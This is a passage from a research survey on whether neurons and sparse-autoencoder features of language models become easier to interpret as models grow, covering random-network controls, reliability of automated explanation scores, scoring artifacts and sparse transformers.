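| Parameters | Neurons | Shared after 52 billion tokens | Shared after 300 billion tokens | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 513 | 517 | 17% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,394 | 1,535 | 12% |
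| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,154 | 5,178 | 5% |

Early in training, the number of shared neurons changed erratically, and the largest model had almost twice as many after 2 billion tokens as at the end. Between 52 and 300 billion tokens, the number hardly changed at any of these sizes, and by then it depended far more on model size than on further training.

These results don't directly measure whether people understand the neurons. A neuron that promotes only a few tokens may still fire in puzzling circumstances, and the matching method misses a readable neuron if the other model spreads the same feature over several neurons. But the results could help explain why Anthropic's raters saw no change with size. For example, if shared neurons made up 17% of a small model, and raters could read 60% of them and 30% of the rest, they could read 35% of all its neurons. If shared neurons made up 5%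 of a larger model, and raters could read 90% of them and still 30% of the rest, they could read 33% overall.

### Why scores might fall with size

OpenAI suggested that later layers are harder to explain. This could lower a larger model's average score only if difficulty depends on the number of layers before a neuron, rather than on the neuron's relative position in the network. For example, if scores start at 0.30 and drop by 0.005 per layer, a 12-layer model averages 0.27 and a 48-layer model averages 0.18. But if scores fall evenly from 0.30 in the first layer to 0.07 in the last, whatever the number of layers, both models average about 0.185. In Llama, later layers score higher, which makes it even less likely that depth is the main reason larger models score lower in general.

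There is better evidence that polysemantic neurons explain why scores are low than that they explain why scores fall as models grow. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorted the text that activates a neuron into groups with distinct meanings and refined a description of each. Together, these descriptions predicted activations significantly better than a single description did. Several descriptions might beat one even for a neuron with a single complicated meaning, but the search for directions in layer 10 also suggests that polysemantic neurons contribute to low scores. The closest evidence on whether neurons in larger models have more meanings is the growing proportion of neurons without a match in other models.

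Larger models' neurons may also depend more on context. Elhage and colleagues saw cases in which a small model's neuron for hexadecimal numbers became several neurons in a larger model, each for a particular hexadecimal character. Dravid and colleagues found that the shared neurons of larger Pythia models responded more to code and mathematics, though all the models had trained on the same text. But not all features split. Gurnee and colleagues found that many stayed much the same as models grew.

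The JavaScript neuron shows that a specialised neuron can be easy to describe, but the right examples may be hard to find. If a pattern occurs in one excerpt in 100,000, a search through 50,000 excerpts has about a 40% chance of including it. If the search misses the pattern, the 20 strongest examples will all be weaker, possibly accidental activations, and even a perfect explainer would write a poor description. Choi and colleagues searched a million conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, which may be one reason for their higher scores.

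The explainer's limits also matter, since even GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Choi and colleagues raised scores by asking for more descriptions and keeping the best. But their human expert struggled to describe the same neurons as the automatic explainer did, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the neurons. Changing only the simulator made a smaller difference on GPT-2 XL, where the average score rose from 0.160 to 0.197 when Chen gave GPT-4's descriptions to Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers.

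These findings don't show whether a better explainer would remove the decline with size, because it might raise scores for small and large models alike. To test this, researchers could have a weak and a strong explainer describe neurons from one family of models at several sizes, with many more excerpts to search for examples. If the gap between small and large models were narrower with the strong explainer, much of the decline would reflect the explainer's limits.

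## Sparse-autoencoder features across model sizes, with random networks as a control

A larger language model's neurons could be harder to understand even if the right directions in its activations were just as clear. Sparse autoencoders find thousands of these directions, called features, and researchers have trained them on models of very different sizes. Where researchers have compared the two, features were much easier to understand than neurons. It is harder to tell whether features become clearer as models grow, because the usual scores also rise with size in untrained networks.

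### People comparing features with neurons

In 2023 Anthropic compared features with neurons in its one-layer language model. One author rated a sample of both without knowing which were which. The raters in the SoLU experiment had looked only at strong activations, but here the researchers divided each unit's activations, from zero to the maximum, into 11 equal intervals, and the rater scored a sample of the intervals separately.

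The rater guessed what each unit represented and gave up to 14 points: three for confidence in the guess, five for how well it fitted the tokens that activated the unit, three for how well it fitted the tokens the unit made more likely to come next, and three for how specific it was. The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 units. The median for features was 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, meaning the rater could not guess what the typical neuron represented.

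A gap of 12 points out of 14 leaves little doubt about which type of unit was clearer, even though a single rater is usually weak evidence. Of the 4,096 features in the dictionary, the comparison excluded 168 that never fired on 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million. The researchers noted that almost none of the very rare features made sense to them. The median of 12 therefore describes only the other 89%. Even among those, weak activations fitted the rater's guesses less well than strong ones.

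Colin and colleagues also found that people understand directions in vision models more easily than single neurons, but they found only weak evidence that features are clearer in a larger network. For language models, the evidence comparing sizes comes from automated scores.

### Larger models and larger dictionaries

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They trained autoencoders on the middle of its residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, another to neuroscience, and a third to transport infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Many features respond to the same concept in several languages, and some also respond to it in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text.

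For four of these features, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activations of each fitted its description. The strongest activations all fitted well. Some weaker activations of the bridge feature were for similar bridges and other monuments. A large model can therefore have features that people find clear, but the study could not show a trend with size. It covered one layer of one model, whose size is secret, and the researchers had picked the four features because they were straightforward.

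They did vary the size of the dictionary, from about 1 million features to 4 million and 34 million. On a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary never fired, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many that fired on the sample.

Anthropic's one-layer study examined how features change as a dictionary grows. In a dictionary of 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a dictionary of 4,096, three did. One preferred letters and another preferred digits, but the third puzzled the researchers until they decoded its examples and found ordinary text. Each of the three is more specific than the original, but someone who doesn't know how base64 works would struggle to understand the third. The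 company concluded that a small set of features gives a coarse view that is easier to understand, while a large set reveals subtler properties.

In automated tests, however, features from larger dictionaries score higher. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, had a language model describe features and then used two tests that are cheaper than the simulation score:

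- In **detection**, a second model reads the description and several excerpts, and decides which excerpts activate the feature.
- In **fuzzing**, the excerpts have some tokens marked, and the model decides whether these are the tokens that activate the feature.

Suppose a feature responds to American football positions. In detection, the model should accept an excerpt about a team's tight end and reject one about *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, it should accept the first excerpt if "tight end" is marked, but not if "had his" is marked. The rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.70 for fuzzing scores and 0.44 for detection scores.

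| What the researchers scored in Gemma 2 9B | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Features of a dictionary with 131,000 entries | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Features of an untrained autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Features with random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Neurons scored only slightly higher than the untrained autoencoder. Keeping only the most active neurons on each token improved their scores, but they remained well below those of dictionary features. Feature scores were lowest early in the network and about level after that, so they did not show the decline in later layers that OpenAI had found for GPT-2 XL's neurons. Autoencoders on the residual stream scored slightly higher than those on MLP outputs.

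Paulo and colleagues studied Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are nearly the same size, so their results compare dictionaries and layers, not model sizes. Even the result for dictionaries may be partly due to the test. Larger dictionaries contain rarer, more specific features, so random excerpts are even less likely to include the near misses that expose an overly broad description. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and expect it to worsen as dictionaries grow.

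Paulo and colleagues also found features that are hard to describe by their inputs but easy to describe by their effects. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma makes the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description covers the text that activates it. They argue that describing features by their effects may scale better. To predict when a feature fires, an explainer has to approximate everything the model computed up to that point, which could become very difficult in a capable model, while the feature's effect on the output might remain simple. If so, input-based scores could fall as models grow even though people could still tell what the features do. Testing this would require running the same experiment on models of several sizes.

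### Autoencoders on networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used five models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They prepared five versions of each model, which differ in their weights or in their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent input tokens).

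| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned weight matrix | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned ones |
| Re-randomised except for embeddings | As above | Learned |
| Step 0 | The random weights from which training started | The random embeddings from which training started |
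| Noise control | Learned | New random numbers every time a token appears |

In the three random networks, a token always has the same embedding, so the activations still carry information about the text. The noise control removes that information by giving the network unrelated inputs even for two occurrences of the same word. The researchers expected this control to score at chance.

The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each version and layer, using 100 million tokens of text. They covered every layer in the smallest models, every second layer in the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer in the largest. Each autoencoder had 64 features for every dimension of the residual stream, and exactly 32 features were active on each token. The researchers drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder and used Llama 3.1 70B to describe them and to complete the fuzzing test.

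The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked excerpt higher than an incorrectly marked one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Scores rose with model size in the trained networks and in all three kinds of random network, while the noise control stayed near chance. The random networks scored clearly lower than the trained one at the smallest size, but their results overlapped at the largest. The random networks therefore gained more from size than the trained ones did.

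Suppose, as an invented example, that trained networks score 0.80 at a small size and 0.90 at a large one, while random networks score 0.65 and 0.88. The trained score rises by 0.10, but its lead over the random score shrinks from 0.15 to 0.02. The large random network scores nearly as high without any learning, so the rise in the trained score alone is not evidence that learning produced more readable features in the larger model.

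The gap may have narrowed partly because scores cannot go above 1, so networks that already score well have less room to improve. Small differences between individual layers are also uncertain. If the scores varied as much as they did in Gemma, where the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.67 to 0.86, an average over 100 features would have a standard error of about 0.014. Neither point explains why random networks improve at all.

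Heap and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained autoencoders for two of the models on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, and when they repeated the experiment on the smallest model with five random seeds. They did not test other families of language models or other explainers. They cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Language may be unusual because words are already meaningful and most are rare, so even an untrained network receives inputs that an autoencoder can separate into recognisable parts.

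An earlier sign of this result appeared in Anthropic's one-layer study, in which researchers shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled network. According to the study's appendix, the human rater preferred the trained network's features, partly because the rating included effects on the output, which make no sense in a scrambled network. But when a language model predicted activations from descriptions, the scrambled network's features had the higher median score. Heap and colleagues cite this experiment as one in which automated scores differed between random and trained networks, but the appendix results are less clear.

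### Features tied to a single token

The scrambled network did so well because many of its features each fired on one particular token, such as "span" or "file", which made them easy to describe and their activations easy to predict. The researchers could not make much sense of its other features, which scored about as well as polysemantic neurons.

Heap and colleagues measured how closely features are tied to single tokens in all their networks. For each feature, they took the excerpts that activated it most, added up its activation on each distinct token and calculated each token's share of the total. If *p*ₜ is the share of token *t*, the entropy of the feature is

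*H* = −Σₜ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is divided equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

In the trained networks, average entropy increased from layer to layer, so features in later layers were less tied to single tokens. In the random networks it was usually lower and did not increase with depth. The largest model provides some examples:

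| Network | Layer | Tokens that activate the feature | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 8 | "Development", "Authority" | Names of economic development bodies and funds |
| Step 0 | 12 | "trainers" | Tennis coaches, training simulators and Asics shoes |
| Re-randomised except for embeddings | 28 | "lat" | The web address of the *Los Angeles Times*, the word "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov |
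| Fully re-randomised | 20 | "Stark" | Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark |

The features in the three random networks respond to a string of letters regardless of its meaning. Even after 28 random layers, the "lat" feature depends only on the input token.

A feature's entropy does not by itself show whether the feature is meaningful. The noise control's features had consistently high entropy because they fired on many unrelated tokens, but their descriptions predicted almost nothing. Comparing entropy with score for individual features is more informative. In the random networks, features that fired on a greater variety of tokens tended to have worse scores. This tendency was weaker in the trained network, which also had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. One would expect such features from a network that had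 learned concepts, but the average score does not separate them from single-token features.

The explainer also missed some very simple patterns. Every example for the "Stark" feature contained the same token, but the explainer described the feature as nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it. A better explainer would presumably have identified the shared token. Better explainers could therefore raise the scores of random networks further and make the average even less useful for detecting what a network has learned.

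### Why scores could rise without learning

An autoencoder can find features in a random network because they are already in the text. Suppose an input **x** is a sum of a few active features, **x** = **Dz**, where **z** lists how active each feature is and the columns of **D** are the features' directions. A random layer without a nonlinear function multiplies **x** by a matrix **W**, which gives **Wx** = (**WD**)**z**. This changes the directions but leaves the same few features active, so an autoencoder can still look for them. In experiments with toy data, Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with a nonlinear function can also make their inputs look sparser, but they do not know whether this effect or the structure of the text matters more in language models.

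This explains why random networks have describable features but not why larger ones have more describable features. Heap and colleagues suspect that dictionary size is the reason. They gave each dictionary 64 features per dimension of the residual stream, so the dictionaries grew from 32,768 features for the smallest Pythia model, which has 512 dimensions, to 262,144 for the largest, which has 4,096. In a small dictionary, each feature has to account for more of the input, while a large one has room for narrow features that are easy to recognise.

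The larger models' features were also rarer by design. If 32 features are active on each token, the average feature in a dictionary of 32,768 is active on one token in 1,024, while in a dictionary of 262,144 it is active on one in 8,192. A change in the features' specificity may therefore reflect the autoencoder's settings as much as any difference between the models.

One of the paper's experiments counts against this explanation. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers also trained autoencoders with only two features per dimension and four active features per token. These dictionaries had 4,096 features instead of 131,072, and the average feature was active on one token in 1,024, as in the smallest model. The scores stayed about the same, even though the small dictionaries were much worse at reconstructing the activations. If dictionary size or rarity explained the higher scores,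 they should have dropped towards those of the smallest model.

The experiment isn't decisive, because it changed two settings at once. With only four features per token, an autoencoder may have kept just the most obvious ones, such as the token's identity, and these are easy to describe. A larger dictionary did raise scores in Gemma 2 9B.

Width itself could also matter. Two random directions in a space with *d* dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√*d*, which is 0.044 for 512 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096. Token embeddings in a wider random network should therefore overlap less, making it easier for an autoencoder to give each token a clean feature. A wider trained network could benefit in the same way. The autoencoder would then separate the network's activations better even if the network had not learned better concepts. Comparing random networks that differ only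 in width, using the same dictionary size, would test this.

Whatever its cause, the rise in average scores is weak evidence that larger trained models have more readable features, because the trained networks' lead over the random ones shrank as size increased. The results also don't show that larger models' features are less readable. A trained network can have the same average score as a random one even if its features represent much more interesting things, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that autoencoders fail to find what training adds. To study scale, researchers could exclude single-token features and compare the scores of the rest in trained and random networks of each size.

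In their Gemma 2 9B comparison, Paulo and colleagues used a different random baseline, an untrained autoencoder on a trained model, and its features scored close to chance. Features from a trained autoencoder on an untrained model can score far higher. Beating the untrained-autoencoder baseline therefore shows that training the autoencoder helped, but not that the features depend on what the language model learned.

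### Feature labels at three model sizes

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether a feature whose label names a topic, such as "diseases and conditions", also fires when the same sentence appears in another language. The study compared Google's Gemma-3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, always with dictionaries of 16,384 features.

Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert between them without losing anything. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and made a reworded version of each, which native speakers checked. Karne tested a feature only if it fired at the end of both the English sentence and the reworded Russian one, and its automatic label described a topic rather than a language or a form of spelling. The miss rate is the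 share of cases in which such a feature failed to fire on another version of the same sentence.

The table gives miss rates for the deepest layer tested in each model, all about 85–90% of the way through the network.

| Model | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.9% | 14.1% | 49.4% | 58.2% |
| 12 billion | 10.0% | 13.6% | 27.9% | 37.3% |
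| 27 billion | 7.9% | 12.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% |

At every size, features missed English least, then Russian, then Serbian in Latin letters, then Serbian in Cyrillic. The difference between the alphabets grew with depth in all three models. Karne links the order of the languages to the amount of training text. Russian accounts for about 6–7% of web pages and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and Serbian websites use the Latin alphabet more often than Cyrillic.

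Miss rates for Serbian fell by about half between the smallest and the largest model, while those for English and Russian changed little. The features of larger models were therefore more consistent across languages, at least in these late layers. But the gap between the alphabets remained, with the miss rate for Cyrillic 1.18 times that for Latin in the smallest model and 1.36 times in the largest.

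Larger models probably know Serbian better, which would be enough to explain the improvement. The fixed dictionary size may also have contributed. Larger Gemma models have wider residual streams, so 16,384 features divide their activations more coarsely. A broad feature for illness is more likely to fire on every translation of a sentence than a narrow one for infectious disease. Heap and colleagues instead kept the number of features per dimension constant, which creates a different bias. Anthropic's 2023 study had already raised the question of how a dictionary should grow with the model.

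Single-word features are unlikely to dominate these results, because English and Russian words differ. Features for shared punctuation could pass the first requirement, but the label filter should remove most of them. When Claude wrote the labels, the features selected in the 27-billion-parameter model did not fire on 77–96% of unrelated sentences, so most of them were not responding only to full stops.

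The miss rate depends little on the labels. When Karne ignored them and used every feature that fired on both the English and the Russian sentence, the Serbian miss rates hardly changed at three of the four layers tested in the largest model. A manual check of 60 misses in the same model helps explain why. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled topic was present in the missed sentence in only 58%. In many of the other cases, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions for a reason its label did not cover. The test therefore measures whether features respond consistently to translations of the same sentence, which they could do even if nobody understood what they were responding to.

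## Whether explanation scores can be compared between models

Much of the increase in neuron scores from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1-8B came from a new simulator. A gap between two models' scores can therefore come from the scoring method rather than the models. Judging such a gap requires knowing how much scores vary for a single model.

### How far scores move on one model

Scores vary slightly even when the same test is repeated on the same autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran the automated interpretability test from SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks, five times on one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. The scores averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Two single runs would therefore have to differ by 2.78 × √2 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. This is a minimum, because the text, the explainer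 and the scoring model all stayed the same.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed these things deliberately. They studied dictionary features from one layer of Pythia-160M and one layer of Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model with 50 times as many parameters, and varied four choices:

- **Corpus:** the excerpts came from the Pile (a mixed collection of text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
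- **Draw:** the explainer saw a different random ten of a feature's 100 strongest excerpts, five times over.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the description.
- **Wording:** the scorer read the original description or one of three paraphrases.

They scored most sets of about 250 features on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether the excerpts that best fit a feature's description are also the ones that activate it most.

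To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance in scores between features, and σ²_within is the variance in one feature's score when the test changes. If the standard deviation is 0.2 between features and 0.1 within each feature, the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. If both are 0.2, the ICC is 0.5, and van der Ben and colleagues call reliability poor below that level. Estimates of the ICC can fall slightly below zero when features show no lasting differences.

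| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

In each cell, the first figure is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. A feature's simulation score on one draw barely predicts its score on another. For one Pythia feature that responds to algebra, all five draws produced nearly the same description, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Because the descriptions were so similar, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation to the excerpts used for scoring.

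Fuzzing was unreliable whatever they changed, but their version of the test scored barely above chance (0.5), with averages between 0.51 and 0.57. Paulo and colleagues had a median of 0.76 for features of Gemma 2 9B. A test that hardly separates good descriptions from bad ones will have a low ICC, so this result may not apply to fuzzing scores elsewhere.

The researchers also compared the four choices with a fifth, which of three autoencoder architectures to use. Architecture accounted for 15% of the variation in detection scores on Apertus and for 3% or less in every other case. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% and the corpus for 38%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since it weighs four factors against one and includes a corpus of computer code. It also leaves out model size, because the researchers analyzed the two models separately.

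### When a drop between two models means something

It may still be possible to compare models when the ICC is low. If errors are independent from feature to feature, they largely cancel in an average over hundreds of features. For detection on Pythia, the ICC between draws was only 0.18, but the average score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63. Changes that shift all the features' scores in the same direction are a bigger problem for comparisons between models.

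Average scores were generally more stable than feature rankings. The ten Pythia features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another no more than random lists of ten would. But the average simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.567 on code to 0.705 on the Pile.

Suppose that a small model averages 0.70 and a large one 0.60. If one team scored the small model on the Pile and another scored the large model on code, the drop of 0.10 isn't evidence of a difference between the models, because Pythia's own average moved by 0.138 between those corpora. The drop would be stronger evidence if both teams used ordinary prose, since Pythia's averages on the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia were within 0.042 of one another. If a single team kept everything else fixed and scored 250 features per model, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the difference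 would be 0.3 × √(2/250) ≈ 0.027, so chance in the choice of features would be unlikely to explain the drop.

Detection and fuzzing averages barely changed from draw to draw, but simulation averages changed a great deal:

| Draw | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.206 | 0.151 | −0.055 |
| Second | 0.273 | 0.205 | −0.068 |
| Third | 0.522 | 0.459 | −0.063 |
| Fourth | 0.081 | 0.085 | +0.004 |
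| Fifth | −0.124 | −0.128 | −0.004 |

If chance affected each feature independently, the average over some 240 features would move by about 0.02 between draws, but it moved by 0.65. Something common to all the features in a draw must have changed, and in the same way for both models. This makes comparisons between papers unreliable. Someone who compared Pythia's fourth draw with Apertus's third would conclude that the larger model's features are far easier to describe. But within a draw the models never differed by more than 0.07, so a team can remove most of the problem by using the same draws for every model.

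Even then, the answer can depend on the autoencoder. The next table gives average scores for three kinds: BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features per token; Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together; and the standard kind, which penalizes activity.

| Autoencoder | Simulation, Pythia → Apertus | Detection, Pythia → Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.682 → 0.508 | 0.657 → 0.700 |
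| Matryoshka | 0.602 → 0.675 | 0.678 → 0.619 |
| Standard | 0.756 → 0.637 | 0.658 → 0.618 |

With BatchTopK autoencoders, the larger model's features are harder to describe according to simulation scores but easier according to detection scores. With Matryoshka autoencoders, both results reverse. The two scores agree on which model's features are easier to describe only for the standard autoencoder. Several of these differences are too large to be sampling error, but none supports a general statement about the two models.

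The two sets of features are not equivalent either. To find about 250 features that fired on the chosen text, the researchers sampled 300 for Pythia but 2,000 for Apertus. On the Pile, they could test 86% of Pythia's sample and 12% of Apertus's. If features that rarely fire are harder to describe, as Anthropic found in its one-layer model, this selection favored the larger model.

### Scores that need no explanation

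Test items can also give away their answers. Chen, whose simple rule beat GPT-4's predictions on GPT-2 XL neurons, found a similar weakness in the fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their descriptions. In excerpts that activate a feature, the software marks only the tokens with at least 30% of the peak activation. In the other excerpts, which have no active tokens, it marks tokens at random, and it marks too many. For features of GPT-2 small, it marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the non-activating excerpts and 1.9 in the activating ones.

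A rule that is given the number of marks on the false items, and uses neither the description nor the text, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over true and false items, compared with 83.8% for the language models that were given the descriptions. A version of the rule that infers the number from the unlabelled items was also more accurate than the models on 500 new features (90.2% to 84.4%).

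The language models do not seem to have counted marks. When Chen rebuilt the items so that true and false ones had similar marks, the counting rule fell to chance, while Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001. In Heap and colleagues' random-network experiments, the noise control stayed near chance on the same fuzzing test, which would be surprising if the scorer could succeed from the marks alone.

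The larger risk in comparing models is that the test items differ between them. Neuronpedia's excerpts for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long, and 91% of the activating ones peak at the ninth token. A simulator that always predicts activity only at the ninth token gets an average correlation of 0.73. The Gemma 2 2B excerpts are 127 tokens long and can peak anywhere, and the same strategy gets 0.003. The language models' fuzzing accuracy was 83.8% for GPT-2 small and 79.4% for the much larger Gemma. This difference may not be due to model size, because the Gemma figure covers only 12 features and the excerpts are more than seven times as long. In a separate experiment on GPT-2 small, using the same features and descriptions, simulation scores were 0.084 higher with 17-token excerpts than with 64-token excerpts.

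Chen did not show that any published ranking is wrong. For 49 features, scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts and scores on newly cut ones had a rank correlation of 0.73. Removing the cues also did not reverse Paulo and colleagues' finding that a larger dictionary scores higher on Gemma 2 9B. It changed the published lead of 0.03 by just 0.004.

### Units judged on their strongest activations

Most scoring methods favour excerpts in which a unit is very active. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much this inflates the scores of dictionary features, using a test that has no explainer. A judge sees five excerpts and has to find the "intruder", the one that does not activate a given feature. The other four activate it to a similar degree. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

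The researchers judged 56 features of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder in 65% of trials overall and in 78% when the excerpts came from the top of the feature's range. Corrected for guessing, this is equivalent to knowing the answer 56% and 73% of the time. Accuracy on the clearest features stayed above 75% even at weak activations, but it fell more steeply on the others. A test limited to strong activations therefore makes features look more alike than they are, and it could also make models look more alike. Accuracy dropped similarly on the harder tasks with vision networks, but neither study compared networks of clearly different sizes.

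Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the intruder test had a correlation of 0.84 with the humans' results, so a language model could run the test on many models. The correlation with the human results was 0.69 for fuzzing scores and only 0.50 for detection scores. Detection was the steadiest of the four scores in van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, but its steady average is of limited use if the score follows human understanding only loosely.

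A feature can also pass all these tests and still miss much of what it seems to represent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model 15 excerpts that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of these new texts that activate it. Among the features they tested from a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, but 82 of those (6%) were activated by half or fewer of the new texts. Badly written texts don't explain these failures, because in a blind check people found 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of real ones.

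Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. It also fell with dictionary size in seven types of autoencoder on both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. One known cause is that a specific feature can fire in place of a general one, as when an algebra feature fires on algebra and the mathematics feature does not. The true decline may differ from the measured one, since the researchers had to exclude 51% of features from the smaller dictionaries and 79% from the largest, mostly because the features were too rare or depended on longer context.

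Interpretability scores tend to rise with dictionary size, while feature sensitivity tends to fall. If researchers give a larger model a larger dictionary, its features may therefore look easier to describe but less sensitive, even if neither change comes from the model itself.

### Which trends survive, and what to hold fixed

The rise in explanation scores from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1-8B is not evidence about the effect of size, because the test changed along with the model. The decline OpenAI found in larger models is stronger evidence because one team measured it with one method, but it could still reflect a limit of that method.

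The rise that Heap and colleagues found across Pythia sizes is also too consistent to dismiss as noise, though random networks show it too. Karne found a larger change, with miss rates for Serbian falling by about half as Gemma models grew, and those rates hardly depended on the descriptions. Dravid and colleagues counted shared neurons in language models without using descriptions. Their counts are therefore unaffected by problems with explanation scores, but they are also weaker evidence about what people understand.

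A new comparison would need to hold at least these things constant:

| Hold fixed | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Explainer and simulator | A different simulator lowered the average for Llama neurons from 0.61 to 0.38 |
| Corpus | Pythia's average simulation score was 0.705 on the Pile and 0.567 on code |
| Number, length and strength of excerpts, and the draws | Draws moved Pythia's average simulation score by 0.65, and shorter excerpts raised GPT-2 small's by 0.084 |
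| Autoencoder type and dictionary size | The direction of the Pythia–Apertus difference depends on the type, and sensitivity falls in larger dictionaries |
| Relative depth | Scores in Llama-3.1-8B fell over the first third of the layers and then rose |

Relative depth is the easiest difference to overlook. Van der Ben and colleagues used layer 8 of 12 in Pythia, two-thirds of the way through, and layer 16 of 32 in Apertus, halfway through. This doesn't matter for their question, but it adds another difference between the models.

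No choice of dictionary size is neutral, because the comparison is biased whether the models have the same total number of features or the same number per dimension. A practical approach is to run both versions and trust a trend only if it appears in both. Using a shared corpus can also be unfair, since Pythia was trained on the Pile and Apertus on multilingual text. Comparing sizes within the Pythia family avoids this problem because all its models were trained on the same data.

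## Networks trained to have readable units, at increasing scale

Researchers who train their own networks can choose the size, design and training data, which are already set in finished models. They can widen a layer and change nothing else, or keep the size fixed and try to make the units easier for people to understand. Anthropic's softmax linear units were an early attempt to make neurons more readable. Newer designs limit how many neurons can be active, remove most of the connections between neurons, or give the network a list of concepts to use.

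### Limiting how many neurons can be active

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer keeps the activations of only the *K* most active neurons on each token and sets the rest to zero. Some sparse autoencoders use the same rule, but here it is part of the language model, so finding the units doesn't require a second network.

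The main sparse model has 8,192 neurons per layer, at most eight of which are active on each token. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from each model in the table, then took the detection test with 20 new excerpts per neuron, half of which activated that neuron.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
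| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Making the dense model 32 times wider raised the score by 0.10, and limiting how many neurons could be active at that width raised it by another 0.20. Corrected for guessing, the scores are equivalent to knowing the answer 13% of the time in the narrowest model, 33% in the widest dense model and 73% in the sparse model. The dense models are a rare direct test of width in language models. They support the prediction that wider layers make neurons more readable, but the effect is modest and comes from one training run per width.

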